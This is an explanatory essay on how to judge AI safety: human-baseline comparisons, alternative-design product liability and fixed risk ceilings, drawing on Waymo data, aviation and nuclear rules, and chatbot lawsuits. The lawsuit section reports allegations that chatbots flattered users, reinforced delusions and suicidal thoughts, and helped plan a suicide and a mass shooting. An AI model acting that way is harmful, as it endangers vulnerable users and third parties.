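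In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system read a short description of a patient, asked questions, ordered tests and then made a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, was right in 80 per cent of cases, or 85.5 per cent in its most accurate setting. Twenty-one experienced British and American doctors averaged 20 per cent on a subset of the cases.

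The gap was that large largely because of which doctors were chosen for comparison. They were generalists, many of the cases were ones they would normally refer to a specialist, and they weren't allowed to search the web or use AI. Since every case was a serious medical puzzle, the test also couldn't measure how often the system would frighten healthy people or send them for needless procedures. The study is good evidence that AI can outperform an unaided generalist on hard cases, but much weaker evidence about harm in an ordinary clinic.

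In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) consider what would make such comparisons valid. They drew up a checklist from research on measurement and applied it to 115 published human baselines. They concluded that existing methods were too loose and too poorly documented to support many claims of "superhuman" performance. Researchers should decide which people the baseline represents and recruit enough of them, because a few of the researchers' own colleagues, working unpaid and in a hurry, cannot represent a profession. People and models should also face the same questions, with the same scoring and comparable instructions, and the published result should include its uncertainty.

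Meeting these conditions makes a comparison accurate, but someone still has to decide which comparison matters. Suppose the human advisers who compete with Model M make 2 serious errors per 1,000 answers, and could cut that to 0.5 by checking their work with an AI assistant. M, which makes 1 per 1,000, would be safer than unaided advisers and more dangerous than aided ones. The aided rate would be the fair baseline if most advisers already used the assistant, but not if few patients could afford an adviser who did.

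### When fewer errors do more harm

A system can make fewer errors than people and still do more harm, because total harm also depends on how much people use it. The estimate that M saves 100 lives a year assumes that everyone who asks it a question would otherwise have asked a human adviser. But M might be so cheap and convenient that people ask it many questions they would never have taken to an adviser. If only half of its questions would otherwise have gone to human advisers, the advisers would have caused 100 deaths, as many as M. If only a quarter would have, M would cause twice as many deaths as the advisers, even though its error rate is half theirs.

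That does not prove that M would do more harm than good, since some of the extra users might otherwise have died for lack of advice. To find out, the developer would have to know what happens to people who do not ask anyone, which it cannot learn by comparing error rates.

Driverless cars raise the same issue. Teoh and colleagues note that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public. But Waymo's cars have injury crashes at 18 per cent of the human rate, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of such crashes rose.

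Millions of copies of M can also make the same error, because they all have the same blind spots. Human advisers differ in training and have bad days at different times, so their mistakes are scattered. Suppose a faulty update raised M's rate to 10 serious errors per 1,000 answers for one month. M would cause about 83 deaths that month instead of 8. Its total for the year would be about 175, still below the human total of 200, so M would pass on its annual figures despite being five times as dangerous as human advisers for a month.

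Shared blind spots also weaken second opinions. Two human advisers who make serious errors independently will both be wrong in only 4 cases per million, but a patient who asks M twice may get the same wrong answer both times. However, the developer can correct every copy of M at once, whereas doctors may take years to abandon a bad habit. Identical errors are therefore most dangerous when they are hard to notice, for example when the harm appears long after the advice.

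A lower total can also hide a change in who gets hurt. M prevents 100 deaths on balance, but this could happen in many ways. At one extreme, the 100 people who die from M's errors would also have died from a human adviser's errors, so M makes nobody worse off. At the other, human advisers would have saved all 100, so M saves 200 people and kills 100 others. The families of those 100 would have a complaint even though fewer people died overall.

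Safety engineers call this risk transfer. In a December 2025 post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles, lists it among the reasons net failure rates are not enough. In its draft principles, the Department for Transport asks that self-driving vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Germany's commission held that those who create risks on the road must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating them.

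Risk transfer can be hard to check for when a group is involved in few crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars collided with cyclists 1.19 times as often as human-driven cars did, but this estimate rested on only three Waymo crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true risk might have been less than half the human one or more than three times as high. Waymo's larger record since then clearly shows a lower risk, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. A regulator who wants to protect every group needs enough data on each, which takes longest to collect for small groups.

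Even where every group benefits, some benefit more than others. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injuries in crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48 per cent fewer in front-to-rear crashes. In the latter, the robotaxi is usually the car in front, and better software can do less to prevent another driver from hitting it than to stop it from hitting others. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars struck other vehicles.

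### Model M against human advisers

M passes the human-baseline standard on medical errors if its developer chooses ordinary, unaided advisers as the baseline and most users would otherwise have asked one. The developer can gather evidence for this more easily by counting serious errors than by counting fatal ones. M makes one fatal error per million answers and human advisers make two. By the rule of three, 1.5 million answers without a fatal error would show that M is no worse than human advisers, but M has only about a 22 per cent chance of giving that many without one. Serious errors are a thousand times as common, so a sample of 100,000 answers would be enough to show the difference between M and human advisers. To draw a conclusion about deaths from that sample, the developer has to assume that M's serious errors are fatal as often as human ones, much as Waymo does when it relies on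 injuries.

Comparing M with human advisers does not help a developer judge the risk that someone uses M to kill 100,000 people. A careless or malicious medical adviser can harm many patients, but advisers do not offer expertise in weapons to millions of strangers. The nearest human equivalent would be an expert willing to help a mass murderer, and such people are rare, though nobody knows how rare. The developer could use another baseline, such as what an attacker could do without M, but would then no longer be comparing M with the people it replaces.

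The developer might instead add the two risks together. With the available filter, M's expected deaths are 110 a year, 100 from medical errors and 10 from catastrophe, compared with 200 from human advisers. Without any filter, M's total is also 200. But this sum weighs the lives of patients against those of people who may never have used M. The human-baseline standard doesn't justify that trade-off, because it compares two ways of doing one task.

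Experience could not confirm the catastrophe figure either. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

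## Must a developer use a safer design when one is feasible?

The alternative-design standard compares a system with a safer version of itself. To apply it, M's developer would have to know which changes to M were possible, how much harm each would prevent and what each would cost. It would not have to know how often human advisers make mistakes, or wait thousands of years to see whether a catastrophe happens. American courts have weighed the harm a change would prevent against its cost for decades, first to judge careless conduct and later to judge product designs.

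### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Judge Learned Hand gave the comparison its best-known form in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge loaded with flour had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sunk. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for pumps in time to save it. To decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame, Hand considered the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the loss if it did (*L*) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (*B*). The owner was negligent if

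*B* < *P* × *L*.

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand thought it fair to require someone aboard during working hours.

Hand may have had the same comparison in mind fifteen years earlier, in a case about tugboats. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes how the court faulted a tug for having no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost because the tug lacked one.

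The formula treats a precaution as if it removed the whole risk. Most precautions only lower the risk, so the fair comparison is with the harm they avoid. If a safeguard cuts the probability of a loss from *P*₁ to *P*₂, it is worth adopting when

*B* < (*P*₁ − *P*₂) × *L*.

The order in which a developer adds safeguards therefore matters. A filter that stops 90 per cent of attacks prevents a lot of harm on an unprotected model, but much less on a model that already has a good filter. At some point the burden of adding another safeguard exceeds the harm it can be expected to prevent, and under Hand's formula the developer may stop.

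The burden is usually measured in dollars, so when the loss may include deaths, comparing the two requires putting a dollar value on a life. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A developer that rejects a safeguard as too expensive has also put a price on the lives the safeguard might have saved, though many people dislike doing so.

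### From careless conduct to defective design

Negligence law judges what a manufacturer did. In the 1960s and 1970s American courts increasingly judged the product instead, and they needed a way to tell a dangerous design from a merely imperfect one. In 1973 the law professor John Wade suggested seven considerations:

- how useful the product is to its user and the public
- how likely it is to injure someone, and how badly
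- whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
- whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive
- whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
- how aware of the danger users are likely to be
- whether the manufacturer could spread the loss through its prices or insurance.

Wade's list became the basis of the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. He didn't say how much weight each item should get, so two juries could agree on every item and still reach different verdicts.

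In *Barker*, the lumber-loader case, the Supreme Court of California adopted a version that favours injured people. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The court reasoned that most of the evidence is technical and that the manufacturer knows it best.

Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published in 1998, the injured person must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. If neither side can show whether a safer design would have worked, the manufacturer loses in California, but the injured person loses in a state that follows the Restatement. The burden of proof could decide many AI cases, because the effects of changing a model are often uncertain and the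 developer holds most of the evidence.

### Proving that a safer design existed

Under the Restatement, an injured person must name a particular design change and show that it was feasible when the product was sold. They must also show that the change could have prevented or reduced the injury with an acceptable added expense and loss of usefulness. At least six design changes are candidates for an AI system.

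| Possible change | Harm it might prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests or answers | Help with weapons, crime or suicide | Blocks some harmless questions |
| Different training | Flattery, encouragement of delusions, confident errors | May make the model worse at other tasks |
| Limits on access | Misuse by unknown people | Shuts out some legitimate users |
| Age checks | Harm to children | Adults give up some privacy |
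| Staged release | Harm that appears only in wide use | Delays the benefits for most users |
| Less capable model | Misuse that depends on the missing ability | Everyone loses that ability |

An article in the National Law Review questions whether this kind of analysis suits language models. Engineers can point to the weak bolt in a machine, but often nobody can say which part of a model produced a particular answer. That makes it very hard to explain what went wrong inside the model, but naming a safer design doesn't always require such an explanation. A jury can find that a seat belt would have saved a driver without knowing why the driver crashed. Likewise, a filter can block a dangerous answer whatever caused the model to write it. Changes to training are harder to assess, because the only reliable way to learn what they do is to train another version and test it.

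Whether a safeguard is feasible depends on the date, since one that is experimental in January may be routine by December. A developer can change an online chatbot every day, unlike a car that has left the factory, so an injured user might point to a safeguard that became available after the launch but before the injury. Published standards can help prove feasibility. Hurwitz and Lu list this among the main reasons that parties bring standards into court, since a written standard suggests that other engineers already knew how to do what it describes.

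A company's later improvements can also be evidence that a safer design was feasible. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). The law-firm article *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death* reports that OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts about distressed teenagers after the parents of a boy who had died sued it. American federal courts do not let a jury treat a later improvement as proof that the original design was defective, since that would punish companies for making their products safer. But they may admit it as evidence that the improvement was feasible if the company denies this.

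Software makes it unusually easy to investigate whether a design change would have prevented an injury. An expert can resend a victim's recorded messages to the model with the proposed filter switched on, and repeat the test many times because the answers vary. But the replay is reliable only until the new answers differ from the old ones, because the user would then have written something else. A determined user might also have rephrased the question or switched to another chatbot.

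Whether a design change is reasonable depends partly on how it affects everyone else who uses the system. Suppose a chatbot ended every conversation in which someone mentioned suicide. It would give no one instructions for suicide, but it would also cut off people who wanted support, nurses asking about warning signs and novelists working on a scene. Some of those people might come to harm because the chatbot stopped answering. Under the Restatement, a change is not a reasonable alternative if it would introduce dangers as great as those it removes.

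### When does a safer design become a different product?

Courts have to decide which features a proposed safer design may take away. A car that could not go faster than 20 miles an hour would be safer, for example, but few people would buy it. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a federal appeals court refused to compare a Volkswagen microbus with an ordinary car, although people in the front of the microbus had less metal ahead of them to protect them in a collision. The microbus had a short front to give buyers more room for passengers and cargo.

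The 1998 Restatement discusses a harder example, a toy gun that fires hard pellets and can injure children. A gun that fires soft pellets would be safer, but if buyers want the gun because hard pellets are realistic, then every safer gun lacks the feature they are paying for.

Companion chatbots may be like the toy gun, because users often want a chatbot that seems to love them, and plaintiffs blame that same imitation of feeling for drawing vulnerable people in. A chatbot that regularly reminded users that it has no feelings might be a safer design, or it might be a product users don't want. For a general-purpose model, it is often easier to tell which changes are which. If the developer removed detailed knowledge of how to make nerve agents, hardly any customers would notice, but removing all knowledge of chemistry would force students and chemists to use something else.

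A useful test is how much of the product's legitimate use would survive the change. The developer's description of its product is a poor guide, because a company that advertises an "unrestricted" model could dismiss every restriction as a different product. A less capable model is the alternative most open to dispute. Developers often sell smaller models alongside their best ones, so customers already accept them for many tasks, but someone who needs the best model for medical research would lose a great deal. Under Wade's list, a court could count the smaller model as a substitute even if the court would not call it an alternative design.

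### Chatbot makers in court

The first major test of these ideas was Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after growing attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that product liability law does not cover services or ideas. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reported that a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025.

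Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The lawyer Rinkerman (2026) explains Conway's reasoning in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google's technology had gone into the chatbot. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

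Garcia's complaints included a lack of age checks, which is plainly a matter of how the app works. A demand for different training is harder to place on either side of the judge's line, because its purpose is to change what the model says. The case settled in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether Character Technologies could have used a safer design.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design under both negligence and strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. They asked for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations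 about suicide methods.

It may be hard to prove that a change would have helped. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT refused many of Adam's questions about self-harm and directed him to other people or crisis services more than 100 times. OpenAI could argue that one more safeguard would have made no difference. Adam's parents could reply that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation after so many warnings, which is the change they asked for.

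On 3 February 2026, a judge signed an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that grouped the Raine case with other suits against OpenAI, twelve in all according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. They blame missing safety features and a "sycophantic design", meaning a tendency to flatter and agree with users.

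Other plaintiffs want chatbots to alert someone. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 on behalf of the family of Tiru Chabba, who died in a mass shooting at Florida State University. Her complaint, as Rinkerman describes it, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Joshi argues that ChatGPT should have refused to take part and alerted a human reviewer who could have involved the police, and that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted the gunman's account. In November, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped her plan her suicide over several months without ever alerting her parents or school, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026).

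An alert would not take away any information from other users, but reviewers would read some private conversations, and police might visit people who had meant no harm. To judge whether alerts were a reasonable alternative, a court would need to know how often they would be wrong.

The companies still dispute that product law applies to chatbots. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In May, in a suit over another suicide, Google argued that a chatbot's changing output is not a suitable target for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A New Jersey bill would settle the question in that state by treating chatbots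 as products, according to the title of EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

If a court rules that a chatbot is not a product, the plaintiffs might still be able to sue for negligence. The judge in the California social media litigation ruled that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. Later, in March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) explains that plaintiffs in a related set of federal cases attacked particular features and design choices rather than what other people had posted. Chatbot plaintiffs can make the same kind of claim, but to show negligence they would still need to identify a precaution that was worth taking.

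Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, but also that users can easily get around some of ChatGPT's safeguards. As of early December 2026, no chatbot case appears to have produced a verdict on a safer design. Plaintiffs have named many alternative designs but have not yet proved to a jury what any of them would have cost or prevented.

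### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give people a federal right to sue AI developers over defective design. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill closely follows the 1998 Restatement. It requires the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

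The bill would settle several of the difficulties with AI. It treats all AI systems as products, and its definition of design covers the choice of training data, training, testing, fine-tuning and even unexpected skills in the finished model. A claimant could therefore propose different training as an alternative design. If a system broke an applicable safety law, a court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce, but a developer that obeyed the law could still be held liable.

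Claimants might be able to avoid naming an alternative. The bill requires one for claims that a developer failed to take reasonable care in designing a product. A separate provision, which does not mention alternatives, makes the developer liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer took all possible care. If the bill passed, courts would have to decide whether people injured by a design could rely on that provision instead.

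The bill has attracted some support but made little progress. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker. Another tracker, PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills, showed only one enacted law on 3 August, which concerned non-consensual sexual images. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed by then.

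### What if there is no safer design?

A very dangerous product may pass the alternative-design standard if nobody knows of a safer design to compare it with. A developer could even benefit from doing no research on safeguards, because it would then find fewer of them.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey tried to close this gap in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983). A man dived into an above-ground pool with about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he hit his head. His own expert knew of no above-ground pool with a different lining. The court held that a jury could still find the pool defective if its dangers outweighed its usefulness.

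The decision worried manufacturers because a jury that condemned this pool would in effect condemn every pool like it. The millions of people who enjoy such pools would have no say in the trial, and another jury might reach the opposite verdict on an identical pool. Legislators, by contrast, can hear from everyone affected, set one rule for the whole industry and give it time to adjust.

A good reply to this objection is that a company that loses a lawsuit has to pay for an injury but can usually go on selling the product at a higher price. If people still want the pool when its price includes compensation for broken necks, they can buy it. But this reply depends on injuries being frequent and small enough for the company to insure against. It works badly for a product that will probably harm no one but might kill 100,000 people at once.

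New Jersey's legislature largely reversed the decision in a 1987 statute. Under the statute, a manufacturer is not liable for a design if no practical and feasible alternative existed. A court may make an exception for an egregiously unsafe product with little or no usefulness if users cannot be expected to know the risk or if the product endangers other people.

The 1998 Restatement accepts a similar exception in comment e to section 2. It leaves room for courts to condemn a "manifestly unreasonable design", one with so little value and so much danger that no reasonable person who knew the facts would sell or use the product. Its example is an exploding cigar. It leaves decisions about widely used but dangerous products, such as alcohol and guns, to legislatures. The AI LEAD Act also lets a claimant win without showing an alternative design if the design is manifestly unreasonable, but it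 does not define the term.

The exception covers products that are both dangerous and nearly worthless. An AI system built only to write suicide notes for teenagers might qualify, but a frontier model almost certainly would not, because it is useful to too many people. The exception is therefore unlikely to cover the most dangerous AI systems, which will probably be among the most valuable.

### Using the test before anyone is hurt

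A court looks for a design change that would have prevented an injury that has already happened. Before release, a developer has to estimate all the injuries that each possible change would prevent, without knowing which changes will matter. *Barker* allows a jury to judge a design with hindsight, which a developer does not have at that point.

Hand's formula suits advance decisions better than this contrast implies, because it uses the probability of a loss before anyone knows whether the loss will happen. A standard economic argument for having courts apply the formula is that companies will save money by taking a cheap precaution if they expect to pay for every injury it would have prevented.

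The economic argument fails when the damage is larger than the company can pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. At $13 million a life, a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people would cost $1.3 trillion, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. M's available filter costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 9 in 10,000. A developer thinking only about lawsuits would buy the filter only if it had more than about $22 billion to lose. A smaller company would save money by leaving it out, even though the filter's benefit to the public far exceeds its cost.

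Kierans and colleagues draw two lessons from nuclear power, which presents a similar problem. American law caps the industry's liability for an accident, but the cap does not limit the damage. Nuclear operators also remain liable when outsiders cause harm that adequate security would have prevented. If courts applied this second rule to AI, a developer could not excuse a missing safeguard just because a criminal exploited its absence.

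A developer that uses the test before release should take on the burden of proof, as manufacturers do under *Barker*, because only the developer can compare versions of a model that nobody outside has seen. It could list the safeguards it considered, test the plausible ones and record why it rejected the rest. Lawyers may advise against this, because an injured person would want to show a jury the list of rejected safeguards. A developer can also leave awkward alternatives off its list, so it would help if outside experts could suggest some.

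A developer that applies the test in advance can also apply it to internal deployment, which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. It can compare a restricted internal model with an unrestricted one. But courts may eventually examine this stage too, since Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### Model M and its filter

The available filter prevents 90 expected deaths a year for $20 million, or about $222,000 per death prevented. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, the filter's benefit is about $1.2 billion a year, nearly 60 times its cost. The filter would still be worth buying if the developer had overestimated the risk fiftyfold, so releasing M without it fails the alternative-design standard.

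The developer might object that the filter will also block some harmless medical questions. Human advisers make one more fatal error per million answers than M does. If everyone the filter turned away went to a human adviser instead, blocking 1 per cent of M's 100 million questions would cause about one more death each year. The filter would have to block 90 per cent of the questions to cause as many deaths as it prevented.

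After installing the filter, the developer might still have to add other safeguards. Another safeguard that prevented 10 deaths a year would be worth up to $130 million, or $1.30 for each medical answer. If a second model could check every answer for less than that and catch a tenth of the serious errors, the developer would have to use it. The human-baseline standard, which M's medical advice already meets, would not require the check.

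The better filter will not exist for six months, so the developer cannot include it in a design it releases today. The developer could wait, but then it would have to take into account the patients who would go to human advisers in the meantime. If the developer releases M now, it should add the filter once the filter is available, provided the cost is reasonable.

If nobody had invented a filter, and no other change would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost, M would pass the alternative-design standard even though it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people. A court could hardly call its design manifestly unreasonable, since M's medical advice prevents 100 deaths a year.

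## Is there a level of risk that no benefit can justify?

The absolute standard rules out any system whose residual risk exceeds a fixed limit, even if nobody knows how to make it safer. Regulators of airliners and nuclear power stations have used numerical limits for decades, and their experience shows how people choose such limits and how firmly they keep to them.

### One in a billion flight-hours

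The maker of an airliner has to show that each catastrophic failure condition in its systems is "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. A failure condition is a state that one or more faults could put the aircraft in, such as losing all its flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft.

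According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance that the American aviation regulator issued in 2024, the number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, so they wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million flight-hours. Adding up the risk from every possible fault was impractical. Instead they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

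(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

All three inputs were rough, but the FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

Besides meeting the numerical limit, aircraft designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If experience suggests that a failure condition can happen, a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion does not make the design acceptable.

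### Limits for nuclear power

British regulators limit the chance that a nuclear plant kills any one person. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the current figures. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year.

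These figures are one person's chance of dying in a year, not the chance that a plant causes a death. If 10,000 people lived near a plant and each had a risk of 1 in 10,000, about one of them would die every year without anyone's risk exceeding the limit. ONR therefore has a separate limit for large accidents. The total chance of accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, should be no higher than 1 in 100,000 a year.

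In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead defined its safety goals as fractions of other risks. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The commission wanted people to bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

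*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), a report by the Health and Safety Executive, which licensed nuclear plants at the time, put the average yearly risk of a fatal cancer in Britain at about 1 in 300. At that rate, a plant could add a cancer risk of about 1 in 300,000 a year under the American goal.

Regulators apply all these limits with some flexibility. The American goals were a policy statement rather than a regulation. ONR's figures have no legal force, and inspectors use them mainly to decide where to concentrate. An old plant that exceeds a limit may keep running if its operator can't reasonably reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to do so later. ONR (2026) intends to update its figures once a government panel of experts has reported on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

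### Where the numbers come from

HSE based its limits on risks that people already ran. It set the limit for workers at about 1 in 1,000 a year, the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE thought that the public should face at most a tenth of this, or 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was close to the risk of being electrocuted at home, which hardly anyone worries about.

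The limits for large accidents have a similar history. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials studied the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. They estimated that, after safety improvements, the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year, and ministers judged this just tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide to how the agency makes decisions, used Canvey to set a general limit for industrial sites: the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

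The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed this way of finding limits in the journal *Science* in 1969. He argued that a society balances risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident records and spending reveal what people accept, which economists call a revealed preference. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary value of the benefits. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from things they can't easily avoid, such as the electricity supply. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

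In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, and they did not see the riskier activities as more beneficial. This is a serious problem for Starr's method. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work in town, and his death rate then shows what he puts up with rather than what he thinks is right.

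A survey of 76 civic-minded people is not a good guide to public opinion either, and participants gave up nothing by saying that the world should be safer. But the levels of risk that Fischhoff's participants called acceptable were also higher for activities with greater benefits. Both studies therefore suggest that most people make trade-offs, and neither found a level of risk that people would refuse however large the benefit.

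### A ceiling and a duty to improve

The best argument for a ceiling on risk is fairness. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people who live near it while others further away share the benefits. If only the totals mattered, a large enough benefit could justify almost any danger to the people nearby. A ceiling limits the risk to each person, however much others benefit.

A risk ceiling alone would be a poor rule because an operator just below it would have no reason to install even a cheap safeguard. HSE also warns that strict limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, which alarms people and wastes money. It therefore combines a ceiling with a duty to keep improving, and divides risks into three zones.

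| Zone | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Maintain precautions; the regulator rarely asks for more |

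HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, explains that a risk in the middle zone is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). People tolerate such a risk, without finding it acceptable, because they want the benefits and trust someone to control it, and they expect that person to keep reducing it.

The ALARP duty resembles Hand's formula but favours safety, because an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. In the symbols used for Hand's formula, that means

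*B* > *k* × (*P*₁ − *P*₂) × *L*,

where *k* is greater than 1. British law doesn't fix the value of *k*. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, and more for deaths that people particularly dread. A guard rail that would prevent one death every ten years was therefore worth £100,000 a year. If *k* were 3, an employer would have to install it unless it cost more than £300,000 a year.

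In practice, the duty to improve matters more than the upper limits. HSE acknowledges that these limits "rarely bite", because most industries are far below them. Construction workers in Britain had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000, a twentieth of the limit for workers. Public feeling can also matter more than the level of risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run such activities, although the risk of death had been low.

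### Risk thresholds for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that AI developers should set risk thresholds as well as capability thresholds, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is in the right place.

They propose using the risk threshold to choose the capability threshold. For example, suppose that M's developer sets its risk threshold for a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 a year. It estimates that ten people a year will try to use M for mass murder and that the available filter will stop nine of them. M then stays below the risk threshold only if it gives the remaining attacker less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The developer asks experts which abilities would raise the chance above that, and makes those abilities its capability threshold. One such ability might be talking a beginner through a laboratory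 step that beginners normally get wrong.

A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after spending heavily on a model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. And it lets engineers replace a safeguard with a better one, because the limit applies to the harm rather than the method of preventing it. But Koessler and colleagues warn that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and that a company that must stay under a limit has a motive to produce low ones. They therefore recommend that developers base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and rely more on risk estimates if these improve. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

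In 2025, Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended specific thresholds for "intolerable" AI risks. They covered eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. They advised developers to aim for good thresholds rather than perfect ones, because the harm could happen before better data became available. As their list shows, a limit on deaths covers only part of what might make a system unacceptable. For example, a model that unfairly denied loans to millions of people would not break a nuclear-style limit on deaths.

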